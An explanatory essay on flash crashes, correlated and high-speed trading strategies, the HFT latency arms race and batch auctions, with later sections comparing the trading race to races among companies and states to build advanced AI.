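A different rule gives a very different count. In *How do participants behave during Flash events*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018) counted only moves of at least 1% that affected two or more trading venues, came with heavy trading, had no news behind them and reversed by at least half within 30 minutes. They allowed events to last for minutes, yet found only 40 in 350 shares over 18 months, or about one per share every 13 years. Their two-venue requirement excludes the single-exchange events that make up Golub's whole sample.

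Other definitions fix the count in advance. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, measured price changes over ten seconds and labelled the largest 0.1% extreme. Two years of trading in 40 shares contain about 47 million ten-second intervals, so this rule will always give about 47,000 extreme ones, and they reported 45,200. That is a reasonable way to collect events for study, but the number would be much the same even in a very calm market.

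### Who trades during the events

Brogaard and colleagues found that in such moments HFT firms usually absorbed other traders' selling or buying when one share moved, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares moved at once. They found little evidence that the firms caused the moves. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that HFT firms trigger the shocks, but found that the firms make them worse. They warn that the results depend strongly on how researchers identify events.

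In Britain, Aquilina and colleagues found that large investment banks and similar firms, which mostly trade for clients, drove the 40 events. HFT firms first traded against the price move and later joined it, and they moved their standing offers away from the best prices. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* is more critical of HFT firms, concluding that they use up liquidity when others most need it, even when an exchange rewards them for supplying it, and that slower traders supply it instead. The studies use different markets and definitions, but most are consistent with the evidence from 6 May 2010 that fast traders worsened some falls but did not usually start them.

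### What a comparison with people would need

To show that machines make markets unstable, a count of crashes would need a denominator, such as the number of shares and days observed, and a record of how often the same programs interacted without trouble. Counting only the crashes would make any busy system look dangerous. In Golub's four months of data, the 5,140 events contained about 97,000 trades, while the full records for those months run to billions of trades and quotes.

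The hardest thing to add to these counts is a comparison with markets in which people did the trading. Nanex's rule requires ten trades within 1.5 seconds, which people on a trading floor could seldom make. The rule would therefore find almost no crashes in a human market, however often prices crashed there, so a higher count after algorithms took over would not show that markets had become less stable.

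Desagre and colleagues mention a simulation in which flash crashes do not occur when all the traders are slow. But a simulated market contains only the behaviour its designers put in, and a real market has fallen sharply and quickly recovered most of the loss when people made the decisions and matched the orders. On 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones index fell 5.7%, and it regained more than three quarters of the loss the next day. The ticker that printed prices fell far behind the trading, so many sellers did not know the current price, much as firms in 2010 did not trust their screens.

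On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, far more than at the worst moment of the Flash Crash. Some large investors were selling by formula as prices fell, a strategy called portfolio insurance. But the New York Stock Exchange still relied on specialists, people responsible for keeping trade in particular shares orderly, and they performed poorly that day, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. So prices can fall suddenly and rebound, and buyers can vanish, without fast machines. Two crashes are too few to show whether people or machines cause them more often, though, and both were much slower than any in Johnson's data.

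*Market quality breakdowns in equities* (Gao and Mizrach, 2016) comes closest to a long-term comparison. It counts extreme price falls that reversed within the same trading day, however long they took. Their average daily frequency was 1.03% over 1993–2013 but 0.34% in 2010–13, when high-frequency trading was well established. This is some evidence against the view that machine trading made markets more prone to sudden falls.

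Exchange rules and other things also changed over those twenty years, so Gao and Mizrach's figures cannot show that HFT made breakdowns rarer. They also found that breakdowns were more likely when shares moved together, and that past HFT activity helped to predict how closely shares would move together. HFT could therefore make individual breakdowns rarer but simultaneous ones more likely.

### Why a low rate is weak reassurance

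The number of crashes is a poor measure of harm when a few crashes cause most of it. On 23 March 2012, BATS, a company that ran a US stock exchange, began selling its own shares to the public. The price opened at $15.25 and fell to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds, and the shares were off the market by the end of the day. Under Nanex's rule, this crash and a 40-cent dip in a $50 share each count as one event.

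If 10,000 small events cost investors $20,000 each and one large event costs them $20 billion, the large event makes up 0.01% of the count and 99% of the loss. A researcher who studied a period without the large event would correctly report 10,000 events and a total loss of only $200 million.

Golub's monthly figures show that a count of events can be a poor guide to their severity. May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash, had 491 events, about a sixth of the 2,919 in October 2008. The May 2010 events were larger on average, at 4.12% against 2.14%, but a reader could not tell even from that average that the whole market had briefly collapsed.

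Frequent small events might still be useful as a warning of large ones. Johnson and his co-author Brian Tivnan compared them to tiny fractures in an aircraft wing, which build up unnoticed until the wing breaks, Gizmodo reported. They pointed to a correlation between events shorter than 950 milliseconds, volatility after 2008 and the Flash Crash. The comparison implies that each event weakens the market, which a correlation cannot show. A crisis could cause both the short events and the volatility, since worried investors send larger orders and market makers keep fewer offers in the book. Braun and colleagues partly attribute the surge of September and October 2008 to the large orders that come with a crisis.

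For rivalry between states, the main difficulty is that there are so few encounters to count. If something has never happened in a number of independent, similar trials, a rough statistical rule puts its chance per trial below three divided by the number of trials, with 95% confidence. If the armed drones of two hostile states met 100 times without a shot, the chance of a fight at each meeting could still be as high as 3%. Another 100 such meetings would lower that limit only to 1.5%.

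Even that calculation holds only if the meetings are alike, and a crisis would change them. American shares had about 11 events a day in the ordinary months of the period Johnson studied and 127 a day in October 2008, so a risk estimate based on the ordinary months would have been too low by a factor of more than ten.

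## Is speed or similarity of strategies the root cause of instability?

Two explanations for sudden crashes recur in work on machine trading. The first is speed. Programs react to each other within milliseconds, so a crash can be over before a person steps in. The second is correlated strategies, which are similar enough that many traders do the same thing at the same time. When a price falls, they all sell, and too few traders remain to buy. Slowing programs down should help if speed is the cause, but if similarity is the cause, slow programs that all follow one rule would still be dangerous, and a fast market with varied programs might be fairly safe.

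The record fits similarity better than speed, although prices can run away without either.

### How selling causes more selling

Suppose bad news makes traders sell a million shares, and each round of selling causes G times as much selling in the next. If G is 0.5, the first million leads to another 500,000, then 250,000, and so on. After k further rounds, the total is 1 + G + G² + … + G^k times the original sale. This multiple equals (1 − G^(k+1)) / (1 − G) unless G is 1.

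| G | Total after 5 further rounds | Total after 20 further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 9.9 | 225 |

When G is 0.5, the selling dies out by itself, so extra rounds add almost nothing, but when G is 1.2, twenty rounds do more than twenty times as much damage as five.

Speed determines how many rounds take place before anyone intervenes. If an exchange needs ten minutes to halt trading, a market with two-minute rounds completes five before the halt, and one with 30-second rounds completes twenty.

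G is the product of two things: how far the price falls when people sell, and how much more they sell when it falls. Suppose each million shares sold lowers the price by 0.5%, and 100 funds each sell 10,000 shares for every 1% the price drops. A sale of a million shares then causes another 500,000 to be sold, so G is 0.5. If 240 funds adopt the same rule, G rises to 1.2. This is how similarity makes a market unstable. Traders with a different rule can undo the effect. If another 60 funds each buy 10,000 shares for every 1% drop, G falls back to 0.9.

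But G can also rise with no change in the traders' rules. If market makers cancel enough offers that selling a million shares now lowers the price by 1.2%, G rises to 1.2 with the original 100 funds. Speed can matter here too, since fast market makers can cancel their offers within milliseconds.

In a real market, G changes from round to round. It falls when sellers run out of assets to sell or bargain hunters arrive, so no price falls 225 times as far as the first shock alone would have taken it. The model still shows why a market can seem safe for years and then fail. Raising G from 0.9 to 1.2 takes only a third more sellers, but it makes the total price fall after twenty rounds 25 times as large.

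### Can speed make programs alike?

Neil Johnson's 2013 paper, which counted 18,520 ultrafast extreme events, also proposed a model that links speed to similarity. In the model, each program picks from a limited set of strategies, which turn recent price movements into decisions to buy or sell. If there are more strategies than programs, the programs spread out and many of their orders offset each other. If there are fewer, crowds of programs place the same order at the same moment and the price jumps. Johnson and colleagues argued that trading in under a second is crowded because a program with so little time can use only a little information, which leaves it few strategies to choose from.

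Programs that look at less price history have fewer rules to choose from, so more of them are likely to share the same one. In a simplified example, each price move is either up or down, and a rule picks one of two actions for each pattern of moves. A rule that looks at the last three moves covers eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule that looks only at the last move covers two patterns, so there are only four. If 1,000 programs choose at random, about four share each rule in the first case and about 250 in the second.

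The evidence that similar strategies cause instability is thin. Johnson and colleagues showed that their model could produce roughly the observed pattern of events, but they did not know what strategies the real programs followed. Counts of these events also showed that many of them could each have come from a single large order, without a crowd of programs using similar strategies.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

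The clearest early case of similar strategies, portfolio insurance, operated at human speed. This method of selling by formula preceded the crash of October 1987. It was meant to let a pension fund share in rising prices while limiting its losses. The fund held mostly shares when prices were high and moved towards cash as they fell, usually by selling index futures. This is sensible for one fund, but when many funds do it, each fund's sales lower prices and trigger more sales by the others.

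In January 1988, a presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported on the October 1987 crash. It estimated that the price falls of 14 to 16 October called for portfolio insurers to sell at least $12 billion of shares or their equivalent in futures, but that they had sold less than $4 billion by the Friday evening. Other traders could work out that the rest was coming and sell first. On Monday 19 October, insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, over 40% of that day's futures volume excluding floor traders' own dealing. People on trading floors carried out these orders, and the cycle of falling prices and selling ran over several days.

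Researchers dispute how much of the crash portfolio insurance explains. Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. Few of those countries had much portfolio insurance, and the US market fell less than most. Portfolio insurance therefore cannot have been the main reason shares fell around the world, though it may well explain why so much of the US fall came in one day.

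### The quant funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered record losses. The funds balanced shares they owned against shares they had sold short, meaning borrowed and sold in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A fall in the whole market should therefore have done them little harm, and the main indices hardly moved on 7 and 8 August.

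Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they calculated what a simple strategy of the same kind would have earned. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, compared with a typical daily swing of about 0.5% in 2006, and then gained 5.92% on 10 August. It lost only 0.43% over the whole week, so weekly figures would have hidden the episode.

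Their explanation is that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down shares that similar funds also owned, and when it bought back shares it had sold short, it pushed up shares that those funds had also shorted. Those funds lost money and cut their own holdings, which caused more losses. Funds that had built their portfolios by methods similar to the first seller's had the most overlap with it and lost the most.

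As more money went after the same profits, the simple strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. For example, a fund with $25 million of its own money and positions worth eight times that, or $200 million, has $23 million left if it loses $2 million. At the same leverage it can then hold only $184 million, so it must close $16 million of positions. A fund with the same capital but a quarter of the leverage, or $50 million of positions, loses $500,000 in the same market move and has to close $1 million, one-sixteenth as much.

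This also suggests that similar strategies are not always dangerous in themselves. Funds that buy whatever has just fallen normally steady prices, and having many of them lowers G. The funds became dangerous together only when their debts forced them to sell.

Speed seems to have mattered later in the week. Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades in a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, to identify one burst of selling that lasted 45 minutes on 1 August and another from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also found signs that market makers, possibly high-frequency funds, had reduced their trading from 8 August. If so, fast traders made the losses worse by trading less, but the funds with similar strategies were already in trouble.

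All of this evidence is indirect, as Khandani and Lo stress. In 2007 they wrote that some insiders already knew what had happened, but by 2008 they doubted that even the insiders had understood the wider situation. That is plausible, because a fund knows its own positions but not how many rivals hold the same ones. The strategy had shown no stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble. The connection between these funds and trouble in other markets had apparently grown over the next nine years without anyone measuring it.

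### Two different programs and a $23.7 million book

The two booksellers' programs that priced *The Making of a Fly* were neither fast nor similar. One set its price slightly below its rival's, while the other added a large markup to its rival's price. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed the listings, suspected that the second seller did not own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, which would explain the markup.

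When Eisen's laboratory first looked, the two copies of the textbook cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen's account, quoted by Adweek, shows that each program changed its price about once a day. Applying the two programs' pricing rules ten times raises the more expensive copy from its first price almost exactly to its peak of $23,698,655.93. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported that one seller then noticed and cut its price.

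Here the equivalent of G is the product of the two multipliers, about 1.27. The loop did not require similar strategies, because each rule was harmless until it interacted with the other. It did not require speed either. At one round a day, an owner who checked weekly would have found the price more than five times higher each time, so the rounds built up because nobody was checking. The number of rounds a loop completes depends on how closely people watch it as well as on how fast the machines run.

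This case of two sellers resembles rivalry between states more closely than the market events of 1987 or 2007 do. In Velez-Green's scenario of a cyber conflict, Country A and Country B each retaliate automatically. If A answers every attack with 1.2 times the force and B with 0.9 times, the product is 1.08 and the conflict grows by 8% a round. If B answers with 0.8 times the force, the product is 0.96 and the conflict fades. This result does not depend on whether the two countries run similar software, so diversity, which helps among many traders, offers little protection between two opponents. Restraint by just one side can help. But two governments may disagree badly about how heavy an attack was, whereas two sellers can both read the prices.

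### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Some events are hard to explain by either speed or similarity of strategies. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and came back up. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a spike in prices. There was no news to explain it.

The market was fast, and automated trading firms did more than half of the trading. But it was about as fast the day before, when nothing similar happened, so speed can't explain the timing. US officials who examined the trading records found no "clear, single cause" (quoted in Svetlova, 2022, *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*), but they found that the number of standing offers had dropped sharply in the hour before. In the model's terms, each order then moved the price further, which raises G whatever strategies the traders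 follow.

Similar behaviour can also destabilise markets when traders stop trading. Svetlova cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, that users who are unsure what their AI tools are doing might all switch them off at once. In the Flash Crash, buyers withdrew in roughly this way when many firms reached their risk limits within minutes of each other.

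### When similar programs do no harm

The best direct measurement of similarity comes from currency trading. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) uses records of trades between the dollar, euro and yen from 2003 to 2007 that show whether a person or a computer placed each order. It measures similarity by how often computers traded with each other. If computers placed half of the buy orders and half of the sell orders, and their orders were unrelated, a quarter of all trades would be between two computers. If computers tended to place buy orders for euros in the same minute, they would have to buy from people more often, and trades between two computers would be rarer.

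Chaboud and colleagues found fewer trades between computers than unrelated strategies would produce, and concluded that the computers' strategies were highly correlated. Yet they found no sign that this made the market work worse on average. Prices became more consistent, because computers quickly removed gaps between the dollar, euro and yen exchange rates. If a trader could turn dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars at a profit, every program that detected the gap would make the same trades, because only those trades profit from it. The trades would then close the gap.

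This is good evidence that correlation alone does not cause crashes. It is weaker evidence about rare days, because a five-year average would barely change if similar programs caused serious trouble on a single day.

Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms supplied liquidity when one share made an extreme move but took it when several did so at once. The firms were equally fast in both cases, so speed cannot explain the difference.

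A likely reason is that simultaneous price moves use up the firms' capacity for risk, so they stop buying when everyone needs them at once. Suppose a firm holds 25 stocks and typically gains or loses $1 million on each. If the stocks move independently, gains offset some of the losses and the typical total gain or loss is about $5 million. If they all move together, it is $25 million. A firm with a risk limit of $10 million can keep buying in the first case but has to sell in the second.

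### Shared AI models: the warnings

Until recently, firms wrote most of their trading programs themselves, and similarity came from shared ideas. If many firms build trading agents on the same few large language models, similarity could arise without anyone copying a strategy. Officials warned of this several times in 2026.

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that AI agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress. She noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her warning concerns a market that does not exist yet, though she thought that could change quickly.

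Adrian (2026), who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial sector surveillance, made a similar prediction in July in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*. He expects that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. He supports this with IMF research showing that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional funds. But that finding is about how often the funds trade, and they could still trade differently from one another.

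Adrian had put more emphasis on speed a few weeks earlier. In remarks to central bankers, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), he worried that fast automated trading would spread to markets with less liquidity and weaker safeguards. Low liquidity raises G and speed adds rounds, so the two together would be worse than either alone.

Events so far offer little support for the idea that similar strategies cause instability. Svetlova quotes Andrew Lo, co-author of the 2007 study, as blaming the plunge in share prices on 16 March 2020 on synchronised losses among AI models. But the pandemic was closing much of the world economy that week, and people without models also had good reason to sell, so the fall in prices is poor evidence that the models were alike.

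### Shared AI models: the evidence

The most direct evidence comes from a simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and measured how closely the rest, which did not help to correct the price, matched across models.

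How closely traders' errors match matters because averaging cancels only the errors they don't share. If each of N traders makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, which implies that ρ is nearly a half. At that correlation, the variance of the average error for 100 traders is about 0.010, roughly fifty times the 0.0002 it would be if their errors were independent.

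Pairs of more capable models had more closely matched errors, but whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. If this holds up, firms cannot get much variety just by buying from different developers. However, the result comes from seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The measured errors also include reasonable responses to other information in the scenario, such as recent price trends. Capable models may agree partly because they use that information equally well.

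Ross and colleagues then ran markets for a single share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained one kind of language model alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when the language models did more of the trading. Chaboud and colleagues found something similar among currency-trading programs.

In another version, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. The benefit disappeared, and with only language models trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. When the true value rose, many agents sold because the commentary had convinced them that the share was overpriced.

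The experiment shows that shared information can make similar agents destabilise a market they would otherwise stabilise. Its setup was close to a worst case, because every agent received the same false claim in every round and the only other traders acted at random, so nobody could recognise the mistake and profit by buying. Real markets usually contain traders who can do this, although for three days in August 2007 too few of them stepped in. Since each simulated market had only one kind of language model, the experiment could not test whether mixing models would have helped.

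Other research has not settled how large the danger is. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI adoption increases risk partly through herding, but such a model can only show that the mechanism is possible. In the simulated fund runs in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), language models behaved less alike than simpler learning programs did. *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, compares portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones built on language models. It was still under way in June.

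Simulations cannot settle how similar the agents in real markets will be, because firms will give their agents different instructions, data and limits. To find out, regulators would need to know which model generated each order. Even account records like those Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the Flash Crash would not show this, because two accounts at rival firms could run on the same model without either firm knowing.

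## What does the race for trading speed show about races to build AI?

Trading firms pay large sums to react a few millionths of a second sooner than their rivals. Speed alone explains few of the crashes described so far, but the spending is a problem in itself, because firms can be stuck in a race that they would all be better off without. Many people say the same about the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI. Economists have measured the trading race closely, so it is possible to check how similar the two races are.

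### How latency arbitrage works

Latency arbitrage means profiting from an offer that its owner has not yet had time to update. Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell 1,000 shares of an S&P 500 index fund for $100.01 each. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, which makes a share of the fund worth $100.05. A few milliseconds later the news reaches ten fast firms in New York, including the market maker.

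The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, and the other nine firms send orders to buy at $100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message comes first, that buyer gains 4 cents a share, or $40, and the market maker loses the same amount. Traders call this sniping. If all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation comes first only one time in ten, so the market maker expects to lose $36 on each jump of this size. To make up for it, the market maker sets a slightly wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which everyone who trades with it pays.

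Everyone in this example had the same information. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the design of the exchange. Because the exchange treats time as continuous and handles orders one by one, somebody wins the $40 even when every firm gets the news at the same instant and has the same equipment.

### Why faster firms don't use up the prize

Competition usually wears away an easy profit. If a shop charges too much for umbrellas, another shop undercuts it. Snipers compete to be first rather than cheapest, and a faster connection doesn't reduce the size of the next price jump. Budish and his co-authors compared S&P 500 futures in Chicago with the main S&P 500 fund in New York. The median opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each one hardly changed.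 They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

A firm therefore has to keep investing just to hold its share. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $10 million a year, and a faster connection costs $4 million. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race. The table shows one firm's profit.

| | The rival invests | The rival doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| The firm invests | $1 million | $6 million |
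| The firm doesn't invest | $0 | $5 million |

Each firm earns more by investing, whatever its rival does, so both invest and earn $1 million each. If neither had invested, they would have earned $5 million each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to stop buying faster connections would help the two firms but not investors, because the firms would carry on sniping at the old speed and would still take the $10 million from market makers and their customers.

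### What the losers' messages revealed

For years nobody knew how much money was at stake in races between fast traders, because ordinary market data include only the winners. An order that arrives too late never appears in the order book, but the exchange sends the firm a message saying that it failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used these messages to identify the losers. Britain's financial regulator obtained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large shares over 43 trading days in 2015.

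"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer in the same share, at the same price and at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

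Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The top six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, since the same firms were nearly always competing. They accepted about 80% of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42% of them, so a good part of their profit came from slower traders.

The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races left the winner with a loss one second later. But there were about 71,000 races a day across the 350 shares, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races cost other traders about 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. This is trivial for a household, but it is about 17% of what investors paid to trade immediately, which matters to a pension fund that trades billions.

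The study's worldwide figure of about $5 billion a year for shares is much less certain. It applies the relationship between race profits, trading volume and volatility in London to other countries, which assumes that exchanges there have similar races. The figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Budish also co-wrote the theory that the study supports, though the failed messages are hard to explain without some kind of race.

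### Batch auctions and why exchanges resist them

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. If the snipers in the earlier example are one millisecond faster than the market maker, their advantage matters only when news arrives in roughly the last millisecond before an auction, or for about one price jump in 100. The rest of the time, the market maker can cancel its offer. If it fails to, several firms bid for the same 1,000 shares in one auction and push the price up to about $100.05, so the market maker receives roughly what the shares are worth.

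Exchanges already open and close the trading day with auctions, and some European venues run short auctions throughout the day alongside continuous trading. But large exchanges have not adopted the reform, and Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading in 2020.

Some exchanges have tried speed bumps instead, which delay orders by a fraction of a second. Delaying every message equally leaves the order of arrival unchanged, so it doesn't stop the sniping in the example. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that accept an offer but not cancellations, which gives market makers time to withdraw outdated offers. Critics object that investors could no longer rely on the offers they see, since a market maker could withdraw an offer after someone had tried to accept it. In 2020, the SEC rejected a proposal for an asymmetric speed bump from Cboe, a US exchange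 company.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2014) acknowledged that batch auctions would need adapting to the US market, where many exchanges trade the same shares and rules tie their prices together, and that the right interval between auctions was open to debate. *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* (2016) describes a trade-off in choosing that interval. More frequent auctions let investors adjust sooner after news, but each auction then achieves less of the trading that would benefit both sides.

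These difficulties probably matter less than the exchanges' own income. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, found that US exchanges earn very little from trading itself, about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side. They earn far more, an estimated $675 million to $790 million in 2015, from selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to the exchanges' own. Batch auctions would make these services much less valuable.

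In their model, if one exchange switched to batch auctions, it would attract traders and make money. Its rivals would then copy it, competition would drive fees back down, and no exchange would earn anything from speed. The exchanges therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, but they can escape it by all keeping continuous trading. This cooperation keeps the race between traders going. Budish and his co-authors suggest that a regulator could end the cooperation without forcing every exchange to change, for example by giving the first exchange that switches temporary protection from imitators.

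### A simple model of an AI race

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

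If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team leads the second by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − D. Its expected utility would then be just under s − D, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team has no reason to overtake if s − D is no greater than (1 − e)s, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance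 falls to 40%.

More teams raise the chance of disaster, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the best of n teams leads the second best by 1/(n + 1) on average. The average chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Losing a race can be much worse in AI than in trading. A trading firm that loses one race loses a chance at £2 and can try again a minute later, and a firm that always loses can leave the business. An AI company that loses might still be profitable, so its e may be well below 1. A government that expects its rival to use advanced AI to dominate it would have an e close to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Sharing the winnings makes losing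 less bad, so companies have less reason to cut back on safety.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", in a sentence Reece (2026) quoted on his blog. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed the letter. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

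On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Gan (2026) modelled whether it would slow them down in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies race to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each company gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and finishing first improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

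| | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| One company follows the common rule alone | – | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 69 | 6% |

If one company slows down alone, the others cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. This reduces risk by only 27% as much as a rule binding all three would. The accord changes none of the reasons for speed, so in the model the companies race just as fast. If the accord's audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because they would offset some of the extra safety by racing faster.

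These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that real companies are in such a race. The common rule is also extreme, nearly halting capability research by leaving it 0.06% of computing power. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The finding that one company's restraint is a poor substitute for a common rule is more believable, because it rests on the same logic as the example of the two trading firms and their $4 million connection.

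### Who could remove the prize?

Sniping is profitable because of a rule that exchanges wrote and could replace. An exchange that switched to batch auctions wouldn't need to limit firms' speed or inspect their equipment, because all orders pass through its computers and a small head start would no longer be profitable.

The prize for better AI comes mostly from what the technology can do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that restraining it is very hard, and that he wrote of trillions of dollars a year. A rule about the order of arrival would not remove this prize, but it could reduce how much of it depends on arriving first. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive cuts research from 50% of computing power to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

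The closest equivalent to a batch auction in Gan's model is complete and immediate publication of every company's findings. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would be late and incomplete, and foreign rivals could read it too. The model also includes only the danger of losing control of AI, not the harm people might do with published findings.

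Most of the calls made in 2026 are for a limit on speed, which is harder to enforce than a batch auction because somebody has to know how fast each company is going. A government could require this of companies in its own country. But stock exchanges have had a regulator throughout, and more than ten years after the batch auction proposal the big ones still trade continuously. In a 2014 speech that Budish, Lee and Shim quote, the SEC's chair was wary of prescribing a trading speed but open to exchanges trying batch auctions themselves. If a well-documented flaw in an ordinary market is this hard to fix, an agreement between states, which have no regulator above them, will probably be harder still. The AI proposals do have one advantage, which is that several leaders of AI companies have publicly asked for their own race to slow down, whereas exchanges profit from the trading race.

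### When racing endangers the racers

The measured harm of the trading race is mostly wasted money and higher trading costs. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the CFTC in a comment letter that batch auctions would also make mini flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting at each price. This is plausible, since many of these crashes happen when few orders are waiting, but their letter does not test it. The firms that race bear little of the harm, so they have no reason of their own to hold back.

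AI companies might have a reason to hold back if their rivals do. Suppose that if either of the two firms in the earlier table invests, there is a 25% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A firm that invests alone now expects $4.5 million instead of $6 million, which is less than the $5 million it would earn if neither invested. If its rival invests, though, the firm still does better by investing, because it expects $750,000 rather than nothing. Each firm should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

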